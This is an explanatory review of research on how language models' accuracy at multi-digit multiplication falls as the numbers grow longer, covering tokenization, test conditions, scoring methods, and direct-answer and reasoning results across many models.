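# How language model accuracy on multi-digit multiplication falls with operand length, and where the errors occur

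## Long multiplication and how models are tested on it

Large language models can correctly explain the schoolbook method of long multiplication, but they often give the wrong product when asked to multiply two long numbers, and their error rate rises as the numbers get longer. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on three-digit by three-digit problems, and it got 59% right.

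Multiplication is a convenient test because a short script can generate problems of any length and an ordinary computer can supply the right answers. Many popular sets of mathematics questions consist of word problems, and *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that a wrong answer to one of these may come from misreading the story, a bad plan or bad arithmetic. Fixed sets also stop being informative once the best models solve them. With a generator, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), changing one integer is enough to produce a harder test. Researchers usually plot accuracy against operand length, the number of digits in each of the two numbers. A problem with two n-digit numbers is called an n×n problem.

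### The method, column by column

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model on 592 × 392, which equals 232,064. On paper, a pupil multiplies 592 by 2, by 90 and by 300, then adds the three rows (1,184, 53,280 and 177,600). This involves nine single-digit products, and the carries are easier to follow if one groups those products by decimal place. The column sum is the total of the products in one place, before any carry from the right is added. The carry is the part of a column's total, including any incoming carry, that passes to the next column on the left.

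| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tens | 2×9 + 9×2 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 2×3 + 9×9 + 5×2 | 97 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Thousands | 9×3 + 5×9 | 72 | 10 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Ten thousands | 5×3 | 15 | 8 | 23 | 23 | none |

An error of one in a single carry can change two digits of the answer. In the hundreds column, 97 plus the incoming carry of 3 makes 100. If that carry is mistakenly 2, the total is 99, so the hundreds digit is 9 instead of 0 and the next carry is 9 instead of 10. The thousands column then totals 81 instead of 82, so its digit is 1 instead of 2. Its own carry is still 8, so the higher digits are unchanged and the answer is 231,964 instead of 232,064.

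For the general case, write the digits of the two numbers as aᵢ and bⱼ, counting from zero at the right. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the rule for column k in three lines:

- column sum: sₖ = Σ aᵢ·bₖ₋ᵢ, over every i for which both digits exist
- digit written: cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10
- carry passed on: rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit, the half-brackets round down, and the carry into the first column is zero. The first line is a convolution. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that multiplication in any positional number system amounts to a convolution followed by carrying.

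An n×n problem has n² single-digit products, spread over 2n−1 columns. Each end column holds one product and the middle column holds n, so the columns of a 3×3 problem hold 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 products. A 20×20 problem has 400 products, with 20 in the middle column. The answer has 2n−1 digits, or 2n if the leftmost column's total, including the carry, reaches ten.

Carries are also larger in multiplication than in addition. When two numbers are added, no carry exceeds 1. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gives the example of 99 × 99, where the carry from the tens column is 17. Doubling the operand length roughly doubles the work of an addition but quadruples the number of products of digits in a multiplication. Some of the most detailed studies of models' arithmetic errors concern addition, and because of these differences their findings may not apply to multiplication.

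### Writing the answer from the left

People do long multiplication from right to left because carries move in that direction, and they write the digits of the answer in the same order. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to begin with the leftmost digit of the answer unless it is allowed to write out intermediate steps first.

In 232,064, the thousands digit is 2 only because the hundreds column totals 100 and carries 10. If that column totaled 99, it would carry 9 and the thousands digit would be 1. Whether the total is 99 or 100 depends on the carry from the tens column. The model must therefore work out both carries before it writes the thousands digit, even though it writes the hundreds and tens digits later.

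In the worst case, the first digit of a product depends on even the last digit of its factors. Gambardella and colleagues give the example of 31622776601683793319, whose square begins with 9, whereas the square of the next integer begins with 1. The first digit of most products is easier to find. For example, rounding the factors of 592 × 392 gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which has the correct first digit and requires no carrying. Gambardella and colleagues think models probably take this kind of shortcut, but they don't test it directly. The units digit is easier still in principle, because it depends only on the units digits of the factors, here 2 × 2 = 4.

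Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long chain of dependence comes from this way of posing the problem, not from multiplication itself. Each step of the schoolbook method involves only neighbouring digits. Wei laid out the single-digit products of two binary numbers on a grid and trained a network with only 321 adjustable parameters to apply one local rule repeatedly. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network made no errors on a sample of 4,096-bit problems. Because the grid supplies the products already in position, this is evidence of how simple the remaining steps are, but only indirect evidence about language models. The paper's test of a transformer, the kind of network on which language models run, is more relevant to them. The transformer learned the single step perfectly on the same grid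 but failed when it had to repeat the step on larger grids.

According to Wei, written working helps because each token a model writes gives it one more round of computation. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists another proposed fix, which is to have the model write the answer backwards, units first. Reversal alone is not enough. Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer on 4×4 problems with all numbers written units first, and it still got fewer than 1% right. The same design reached 100% when the training examples included the intermediate steps at first and then gradually dropped them.

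### How a model reads a number

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary and may contain more than one digit. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens before the model receives it. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how different models' tokenizers have split numbers. GPT-3's tokenizer built its vocabulary from strings that were frequent in its training text, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. Google's PaLM and the first two generations of Llama gave every digit its own token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

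Most later models split numbers into single digits or groups of up to three. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-4o and GPT-5 use groups of three. They infer the same for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from the token counts the company returns to users. Google's Gemma 3 uses one token per digit, and Gemini 2.5 apparently does too. Among the small open models that Bolton and colleagues tested, Llama 3 has tokens of up to three digits and Alibaba's Qwen models have one token per digit.

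When digits are grouped from the left, the decimal place of each digit depends on the length of the whole number, as *IGC* (2025) explains for Llama 3.1. The number 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, where a person would write 8,302,080. The token 592 means 592 when it stands alone, but 5,920 at the start of 5923.

Singh and Strouse measured how much this lowers accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Adding commas, which forces the groups to line up from the right, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators in the same positions worked about as well, while extra spaces around the plus and equals signs did not help. This suggests that the improvement came from the alignment of the groups rather than the familiarity of commas or the additional tokens. Bie and colleagues found a related pattern in GPT-5, whose accuracy on long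 additions is higher at every third length, where the digits divide evenly into threes. Accuracy on multiplication could also rise at certain lengths for this reason, with no change in how the model handles the products and carries.

### Four test conditions

A score depends heavily on what the model may do before it answers.

In the direct-answer condition, the model must give the product immediately. Bolton and colleagues prompted models with only the two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign, and allowed ten tokens for the reply. Chat models are usually given an instruction, such as the "Write just the answer" that Bie and colleagues used for addition. Such an instruction affects only the visible reply. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can do hidden reasoning before they reply, and Bie and colleagues do not report a reasoning setting for either model.

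In written working, also called chain of thought or a scratchpad, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. For 23 × 17 it might write 23 × 10 = 230, then 23 × 7 = 161, then 230 + 161 = 391. Dziri and colleagues used a stricter form. They represented the schoolbook method as a graph, with partial results as nodes and arrows from each result to the steps that use it, then wrote the graph out as text with each step after the ones it depends on. This lets researchers check each line separately and see whether an error began there or came from an earlier line.

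Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write out long working without being asked. The tester can often set a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use before it answers. Kreitner and colleagues gave eight leading models calculations on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. On the harder kinds of calculation, including multiplication, the models that did well used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation.

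Finally, the model may have a calculator or write and run code. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script to add numbers. It still made occasional errors when it did not call the tool or copied the result incorrectly. *IGC* describes a calculator built into the language model.

Multiplication tests measure different abilities depending on how the model is allowed to answer. A direct answer tests what the network can compute internally as it writes each token of the product. Written working tests whether the model can carry out and copy many small steps, and a long thinking budget also gives it room to check its work and start again. A model that can run code only has to pass on the problem and report the result. Comparing GPT-4 answering directly with GPT-5 after 20,000 tokens of reasoning would change both the model and the task,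 so it would be impossible to tell how much each contributed to the rise in accuracy.

When a model is available only through a company's interface, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is multiplying without tools. Bai and colleagues caution that some proprietary models that multiply correctly may be relying on tools. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators. The visible reasoning looked like hand calculation, and the answers were often wrong, which would be odd if the models had used a calculator. Kreitner and colleagues still treat the scores of proprietary models as upper bounds.

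### Scoring an answer

Exact-match accuracy is the share of problems in which every digit of the product is right. An answer of 231,964 to 592 × 392 gets no credit under exact match, because the correct product is 232,064. Digit-by-digit scoring compares each decimal place and counts four of the six digits as correct. Longer products have more digits to get right, so exact-match accuracy can fall steeply even when most digits in the answers are correct.

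When an answer has the wrong length, its digit score depends on how the numbers are aligned. If a model drops the zero from 232,064 and writes 23,264, aligning the numbers from the left gives three matching digits, and aligning them from the right gives two. A high digit score also does not mean that the answer is close. The number 732,064 has five of the six digits right but is too large by 500,000.

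Kreitner and colleagues therefore add a partial-credit score based on relative error. They divide the difference between the answer and the true value by the sum of the two, take the logarithm, and rescale the result to give roughly the share of fifteen significant digits that are correct before the first error. On this scale, 231,964 scores about 0.24 and 732,064 about 0.02, although 732,064 has more correct digits.

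Measured accuracy also depends on the grading rules and the choice of problems. Bie and colleagues remove commas and accept a reply if it contains the right number anywhere, even if the model then settles on a different one. They mark a number with a space in the middle as wrong. Difficulty also varies among problems with the same operand length. Bolton and colleagues contrast 40 × 22 = 880, which needs no carries, with 99 × 55 = 5,445, which needs carries from three columns. They tested all 8,100 of the 2×2 problems, but only a random sample of 3,000 of the 810,000 3×3 problems. Tests with longer operands usually rely on random samples too.

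### Three explanations

One explanation for the fall in accuracy is that each step fails independently with the same small probability p, so all N steps succeed with probability (1−p)^N. Another is that the model follows the procedure up to some length and beyond it guesses, skips steps or answers early. A third is that the model never learned a general procedure, and its correct answers come from shortcuts learned in training that work mainly on short or familiar numbers.

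Dziri and colleagues suggested that models take shortcuts by matching pieces of a problem to calculations seen in training, and that early errors spread through the later steps. A model's ability to recite the schoolbook method is weak evidence against the shortcut explanation. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

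Zhang (2025) goes further in *Comprehension Without Competence*, arguing that these networks are designed in a way that makes them unable to execute such procedures reliably without outside help or written steps. Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer to 100% accuracy on 4×4 problems with no written steps left in its output, which is a counterexample at that length. Their result leaves open whether a transformer can learn a procedure that works at every length.

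## Accuracy when the model must answer at once

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 2,000 random multiplication problems of the form "What is 24 times 42?" and accepted only the exact product. GPT-3 got 19.8% right when the prompt contained only the question (zero-shot), 27.4% when it also included one solved example, and 29.2% when it included several (few-shot).

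OpenAI called this two-digit multiplication, but it drew both factors from 0 to 99. One in ten numbers in that range has a single digit, so about 19% of the problems had at least one single-digit factor. If GPT-3 solved all of those in the few-shot test, it solved only about 13% of the problems with two two-digit factors. If it solved none of them, which is unlikely, it solved about 36%. Either way, it failed on most problems with two two-digit factors. OpenAI's arithmetic tests did not include multiplication of longer numbers.

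Between January and May 2023, Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, questions such as "What is 4 times 32?", using 500 test problems per task. The difficulty began at three digits. When both numbers had three digits (3×3), GPT-4 got 59% right and ChatGPT got 55%. GPT-4 fell to 4% at 4×4, and accuracy was near zero on the largest problems, which went up to 5×5. Adding solved examples that didn't show the steps barely helped.

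The zero-shot question did not forbid written steps, so these scores may include some answers reached with a little working. But any such working fell well short of the full method. When Dziri and colleagues showed GPT-4 worked examples to imitate, its 3×3 score rose from 59% to 92%.

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on every combination of operand lengths from one to five digits. Their prompt, too, was only the question "What is a * b?" with the numbers filled in. The grid gives the percentage of exact answers.

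| Digits in second number | First number: 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 75 | 58 |
| 3 | 100 | 93 | 59 | 24 | 18 |
| 4 | 98 | 80 | 28 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 96 | 60 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal agrees closely with the results of Dziri and colleagues. Answer length and the amount of work grow together on the diagonal, and the rest of the grid helps to separate them. Multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit gives an answer of five or six digits, and so does a 3×3 problem. GPT-4 got at least 96% of the 5×1 problems right but only 59% of the 3×3 problems, so answer length alone cannot explain the drop.

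The number of single-digit products predicts accuracy much better. A 3×3 problem has nine and a 5×2 problem has ten, and GPT-4 scored about the same on both (59% on 3×3, and 58% or 60% on 5×2, depending on which number came first). It scored 75% to 80% on problems with eight products, 24% to 28% on those with twelve, 12% to 18% on those with fifteen, and 5% on those with sixteen.

### Networks trained to multiply without steps

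Low scores like these could mean that the network cannot do enough computation before it answers, or that it saw too few multiplications in training. Dziri and colleagues tried to settle this by training GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million problems with their answers, covering nearly every possible pair of numbers up to 3×3 and 4×2 digits. The model became almost perfect on held-out problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. They then extended the training to 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, but the model did not improve on the larger problems.

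Shen and colleagues got much further with a far smaller network of 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They trained it to give the product directly, using 300,000 problems with factors of one to five digits and each digit as its own token. With the numbers written in ordinary form, it scored 67% on 3×3-digit problems, 8% on 4×4 and 1% on 5×5, close to GPT-4's accuracy at the same sizes.

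They then changed only how the numbers were written. Padding every number with zeros to a fixed length raised the 5×5 score to 59%. Writing the product with its units digit first, without padding, left the score at 2%, but doing both raised it to 100%. When they trained the network on factors of up to 15 digits in this combined format, it scored 100% (to the nearest percent) at 12×12 and 84% at 15×15.

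Shen and colleagues argue that padding helps because it gives short and long problems the same layout, so a rule the network learns on easy cases carries over to hard ones. This may also explain why reversal alone did not help the small transformer that Bai and colleagues trained on 4×4 problems. Mixing short and long problems in a common layout seems to matter at least as much as the direction of writing. Using one token per digit is not enough either. Dziri and colleagues trained a larger GPT-2 model that way on 90 million problems of up to 4×4, and it still failed at 3×3.

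GPT-4's failure at 4×4 therefore shows how a general-purpose model performs when someone types an ordinary question, without padding the numbers or reversing the answer. It is little evidence of what a network of its size could learn to do without written steps.

### Four-digit problems in 2026

Later small models did no better than GPT-4 on long factors. The blog report *Characterizing arithmetic length generalization performance in large language models* found that GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a small Gemma model all dropped to 0% accuracy on multiplications beyond three digits.

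Larger models have since passed that point. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) chose four-digit problems for their main test because three-digit problems had become too easy, with most models solving more than 90% of them without reasoning. They write that five-digit problems are beyond frontier models unless the models write out their reasoning, but they give no scores for either length.

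Their 4×4 test is stricter than the GPT-4 tests of 2023. They gave 13 models the same 1,000 random problems, each preceded by ten solved examples, and told the models to reply immediately with only the number. They switched off the models' reasoning setting and, where the company's interface allowed it, began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next.

Scores ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and Kimi K2.5 92.0%. Claude Opus 4.5, at 71.8%, was in a middle group with DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, while GPT-5.2 scored 33.2%. With 1,000 problems, a score near 70% has a sampling error of about three points either way.

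Baherwani and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. The interfaces for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not let the researchers write the start of the model's reply. Some models also wrote out steps despite the instruction, especially on harder problems. The researchers discarded those replies, which can make the remaining problems easier on average. They measured the effect on a separate test of nested arithmetic, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% in a configuration where it wrote out reasoning in 61% of its replies, and 57% to 58% in configurations that almost eliminated such replies. GPT-5.5's 98.5% could be too high for the same reason.

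The other problem is that the score depends on how the model is run. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through an online service but 90.6% on the same problems when the researchers ran it themselves. Without the ten solved examples, their own copy scored 0.0%. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to multiply. They probably showed it how to give a short answer, so the 0.0% probably reflects a failure of format more than of arithmetic.

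### Filler tokens

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether a model multiplies better when meaningless text separates the question from the answer. They inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens) after each question, including those in the ten examples. The sequence was always the same, so it held no information about the problem, but it gave the network extra rounds of computation before the answer, as written working does.

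With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8%. Six other models gained between 3 and 7.3 points, including DeepSeek V3.2 (70.6% to 77.9%) and Llama 4 Maverick (77.0% to 82.7%). Four models scored slightly lower, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had little room to improve.

Repeating the word "pause" as filler after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points. Putting the same filler before the question raised it by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The model processes text in order, so it cannot begin computing the answer at tokens that come before the question. This difference would be expected if the model used the filler to compute the product.

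Other results are harder to fit to that explanation. Without solved examples, several kinds of filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication, and the gain remained when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from using any earlier text. The filler must have helped in some other way, since the network could not have been working on the factors at those tokens. The choice of filler also had large effects. In the researchers' own copy of Qwen3.5-397B, the Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while a list of animals cut it from 90.6% to zero because the model gave very long answers instead of short ones.

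Filler can raise a direct-answer score by as much as ten points, but the reason is unclear and may differ between models. Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains are small compared with those from written reasoning.

### The same problems as text, images and speech

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* covers a range of operand lengths and input formats. Its test set contains 10,000 problems, each available as typed text, as an image and, for models that accept it, as audio. The text and images show the factors in either numerals or words.

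The paper measures difficulty by "arithmetic load", C, which is the total number of digits in the two factors multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. For example, 47 × 36 has four digits, all nonzero, so C is 16. Two n-digit numbers without zeros have C = 4n², so C is 36 for two 3-digit numbers, 64 for two 4-digit numbers and 100 for two 5-digit numbers. Zeros lower the load because they remove products from the calculation. The blog report on GPT-4o-mini likewise found 48346 harder for the model than 480000, though the second number is longer.

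For each model and format, the researchers fitted a curve of accuracy against C and reported the value of C at which it crosses 50%. With typed numerals, the curves for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash cross at about 53, between 3×3 and 4×4. GPT-5.4 crosses at 69, Grok 4.20 at 70 and Qwen3-VL-235B at 74, all slightly beyond 4×4.

Changing the format usually moved these points very little. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 52.6 and 54.0 in all five formats, including speech. The largest drops came with images of numbers written in words, where GPT-5.4 fell from 69 to 61 and Grok 4.20 from 70 to 51. Even Grok's drop is equivalent to only about half a digit of operand length. Models read or heard the numbers with over 99% accuracy in every medium, so most of the errors come from the calculation.

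How these models split the digits of the question into tokens is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. A factor spelled out in words does not reach the model as groups of three digits, yet GPT-4o's 50% point was the same for typed words and typed numerals, and GPT-5.4's differed by less than one. How the models split the digits of the answer could still matter.

The models may have written out steps before answering, so these scores don't cleanly measure direct-answer accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost certainly did, since it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models. It made no errors up to C = 100 and began to fail only near C = 360, on problems such as 1632178320 × 5683473970.

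### How far the drop has moved

The table gives scores in percent by operand length. Each arrow points from a model's score without filler to its score with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The percentages in the last five rows are estimates for numbers without zeros, calculated by putting C = 16, 36, 64 and 100 into the fitted curves from *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*.

| Model | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | Test condition |
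|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 19.8 | – | – | – | Question only; factors from 0 to 99 |
| GPT-3, one-shot | 27.4 | – | – | – | One example; factors from 0 to 99 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 29.2 | – | – | – | Several examples; factors from 0 to 99 |
| ChatGPT (Dziri and colleagues) | – | 55 | – | – | Question only; steps not forbidden |
| GPT-4 (Dziri and colleagues) | – | 59 | 4 | near 0 | Question only; steps not forbidden |
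| GPT-4 (Shen and colleagues) | 98 | 59 | 5 | 0 | Question only; steps not forbidden |
| Qwen3.5-397B | – | – | 99.3 → 99.2 | – | Ten examples; steps blocked |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 98.5 → 100.0 | – | Ten examples; replies with steps discarded |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 96.0 → 97.0 | – | Ten examples; steps blocked |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | – | 92.0 → 95.1 | – | Ten examples; steps blocked |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | – | 77.0 → 82.7 | – | Ten examples; steps blocked |
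| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 71.8 → 81.8 | – | Ten examples; steps blocked |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | – | – | 70.6 → 77.9 | – | Ten examples; steps blocked |
| Qwen3-235B | – | – | 69.6 → 69.2 | – | Ten examples; steps blocked |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 65.7 → 72.8 | – | Ten examples; replies with steps discarded |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 61.0 → 65.8 | – | Ten examples; steps blocked |
| GLM-5 | – | – | 42.2 → 39.2 | – | Ten examples; steps blocked |
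| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 33.2 → 30.9 | – | Ten examples; replies with steps discarded |
| GLM-4.7 | – | – | 31.5 → 35.8 | – | Ten examples; steps blocked |
| GPT-4o | >99 | 91 | 18 | <1 | Fitted curve; steps not ruled out |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | >99 | 90 | 21 | <1 | Fitted curve; steps not ruled out |
| Grok 4.20 | >99 | 98 | 67 | 3 | Fitted curve; steps not ruled out |
| GPT-5.4 | >99 | 99 | 68 | 1 | Fitted curve; steps not ruled out |
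| Qwen3-VL-235B | >99 | 97 | 72 | 8 | Fitted curve; steps not ruled out |

GPT-3 failed on most problems at 2×2. GPT-4 got about half right at 3×3, and many of the 2026 models do so at around 4×4. The length at which accuracy drops has therefore increased by about two digits per operand in six years, and by somewhat more for the few models that are nearly perfect at 4×4. A 4×4 problem has four times as many single-digit products as a 2×2 problem, so the gain is larger than it sounds.

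Accuracy seems to fall about as steeply for GPT-5.4 as it did for GPT-4, but one digit later. GPT-4 went from 98% to 59% to 5% as the factors grew from two digits to four, while the estimates for GPT-5.4 go from 99% to 68% to 1% between three digits and five. The comparison is rough because the researchers fitted a type of curve that is always S-shaped and could hide a sudden break or a long tail. The shape alone also doesn't show whether a constant rate of errors per step could produce a fall this steep.

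The evidence is least certain for the best models at five digits. If Baherwani and colleagues are right that every frontier model fails at such problems when it answers at once, then GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B must go from almost no errors to mostly errors when each factor grows from four digits to five. That drop would be sharper than GPT-4's, but confirming it would require measured 5×5 scores for both models.

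## Accuracy when the model reasons before answering

Reasoning models can multiply much longer numbers than models that answer at once. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with the earlier GPT-4o. He reported in the university's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits. A 9×9 problem has 81 single-digit products, about five times as many as a 4×4 problem.

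The University of Waterloo interview gives only these two thresholds, without accuracy figures, the number of problems or a definition of "struggles", so o1's accuracy could have fallen either gradually or suddenly around nine digits. Deng saw the failure as a sign that o1 had trouble generalizing. He said a language model trained on numbers of up to nine digits typically can't move on to ten, although a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers easily can. But he pointed out that companies like OpenAI have not fully disclosed their training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether o1's training examples stopped at nine digits or whether small errors become likely to spoil the answer at about that length.

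The limit also seems to depend on the prompt. A reader commenting on an article in the newsletter Understanding AI reported asking o1 to use the "grade school" algorithm and show every step, including carries. In a few informal trials, o1 usually got five-digit problems right but failed every 6-digit by 6-digit problem. The reader suspected that specifying the algorithm had made the task harder.

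### The same model with more and less reasoning

GPT-4o and o1 are different models, so Deng's comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues tested several models twice on the same 500 multiplication problems, once with as much reasoning as the settings allowed and once with little or none. GPT-5 got 97.8% of the problems exactly right at its "high" reasoning setting and 14.2% at "minimal". Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42.2% with a thinking budget of 32,768 tokens and 20.6% with a budget of 128.

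The table gives their partial-credit scores for multiplication. A score of 100 means that every answer was exactly right or very nearly so.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.9 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38.5 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 44.9 |

GPT-5 has the lowest score in the first column and the highest in the second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the first column and comes fourth in the second. A model's direct-answer accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy with reasoning. A large thinking budget doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a budget of 24,576 tokens and gained only 12 points. One possible reason is that models don't always use their full budget. Dalton (2025) reports in *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic*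 that reasoning models write fewer thinking tokens once the numbers pass a certain length.

These scores are averages over problems of many sizes. Kreitner and colleagues used factors with up to 15 significant digits, some of them decimals or negative numbers, and drew the combined number of digits evenly from a range that began at two, so many of the problems were short. They also let the models round non-integer answers to 15 significant digits, whereas the full product of two 15-digit numbers has 29 or 30. GPT-5's 97.8% is strong evidence that reasoning helps, but it does not measure accuracy on 15×15 problems alone.

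### DeepSeek-R1 at five digits

Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, found that DeepSeek-R1 multiplied less accurately than DeepSeek-V3, even though R1 is a reasoning model built on V3. They wrote ten 5×5 problems and ran each model on the full set three times.

| Model | Type | Correct out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Reasoning | 30 |
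| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 2 |

Zhang and Graf set up all four models to give full step-by-step solutions, so V3 and GPT-4o could also use written working. V3, a non-reasoning model, scored 28 out of 30 while showing its steps, so this score doesn't measure its accuracy when it must answer at once.

Thirty answers to ten problems are not thirty independent trials, because each easy or hard problem counts three times. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap between V3 and R1. V3 missed two problems in its first run and none in the other two, so it must have been right more often than R1 on at least eight of the ten, whichever problems R1's four correct answers fell on. Chance could explain the gap between V3 and o1, however. A model that gets 93% of such problems right, as V3 did, would score a perfect 30 about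 one time in eight even if every answer were independent.

The result for R1 conflicts with a larger test. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, tested the model six times on each of 40 pairs of numbers at every operand length, for 240 answers per length, and allowed up to 32,000 tokens. R1 always succeeded on problems up to 6×6, had mixed results from 7×7 to 11×11, and almost always failed beyond 12×12. If R1 is that reliable at 5×5, getting only four out of thirty by chance is practically impossible, so the two groups must have run the model differently in some way.

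Zhang and Graf attribute R1's errors to "overthinking". They found that its solutions reflected excessively on intermediate steps and overlooked necessary parts of the calculation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports evidence of a related effect, but only for longer numbers. Between 7×7 and 11×11, accuracy rose as the working got longer, then fell considerably when it became extremely long. Up to 6×6, R1 was right however much it wrote, so overthinking alone is a weak explanation for failures at 5×5.

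A limit on output length could explain both results. R1 writes a long chain of working before its answer, while V3 goes straight to a much shorter solution. A limit of a few thousand tokens could cut R1 off in the middle of its checking and leave V3 unaffected. Zhang and Graf give no token limit or sampling temperature in their methods section and don't report that any answers were cut off, so this is a guess. The request for a full solution may also have mattered, since a model can reach the right product in its reasoning and then make a mistake while writing the steps out again.

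The larger test deserves more weight in judging R1's ability at five digits. It has eight times as many answers per length and four times as many different problems, and its paper states the settings. A model is very unlikely to get 5×5 problems right every time by chance, whereas many faults in a test's set-up can produce a low score. Zhang and Graf's result is still a useful warning that a reasoning model can lose most of its advantage under conditions that look ordinary.

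A pair of GPT-4o agents that discussed each problem and checked each other's work got 14 of the 30 answers right, against 2 for GPT-4o alone. Checking probably also explains part of the gain from reasoning models, because they can review their own working before they answer.

### Seven fixed problems, a year apart

*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check by S. Anand, covers many more models but very few problems. Anand gave every model the same seven multiplications:

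- 12 × 12
- 123 × 456
- 1,234 × 5,678
- 12,345 × 6,789
- 123,456 × 789,012
- 1,234,567 × 8,901,234
- 987,654,321 × 123,456,789

In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models did best, with six out of seven problems correct. No model got credit for the nine-digit problem. Anand updated the check in June 2026 with newer models and five attempts per problem. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4 Mini got 30 each. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

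The apparent jump from zero to perfect on the nine-digit problem may be partly a marking error. The correct product is 121,932,631,112,635,269. JavaScript, which produced the 2025 answer key, stores ordinary numbers with 53 binary digits of precision. At this size it can store only multiples of 16, so it rounded the product. If a model gave the exact answer in 2025, the script may therefore have marked it wrong, depending on how it compared the two numbers. Anand corrected the key in 2026 but did not rerun the older models.

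The seven-digit problem is a safer comparison because JavaScript can store its 14-digit product exactly. In 2025, only OpenAI's reasoning models solved it. In 2026, the three models with perfect scores, each from a different company, solved it in all five attempts.

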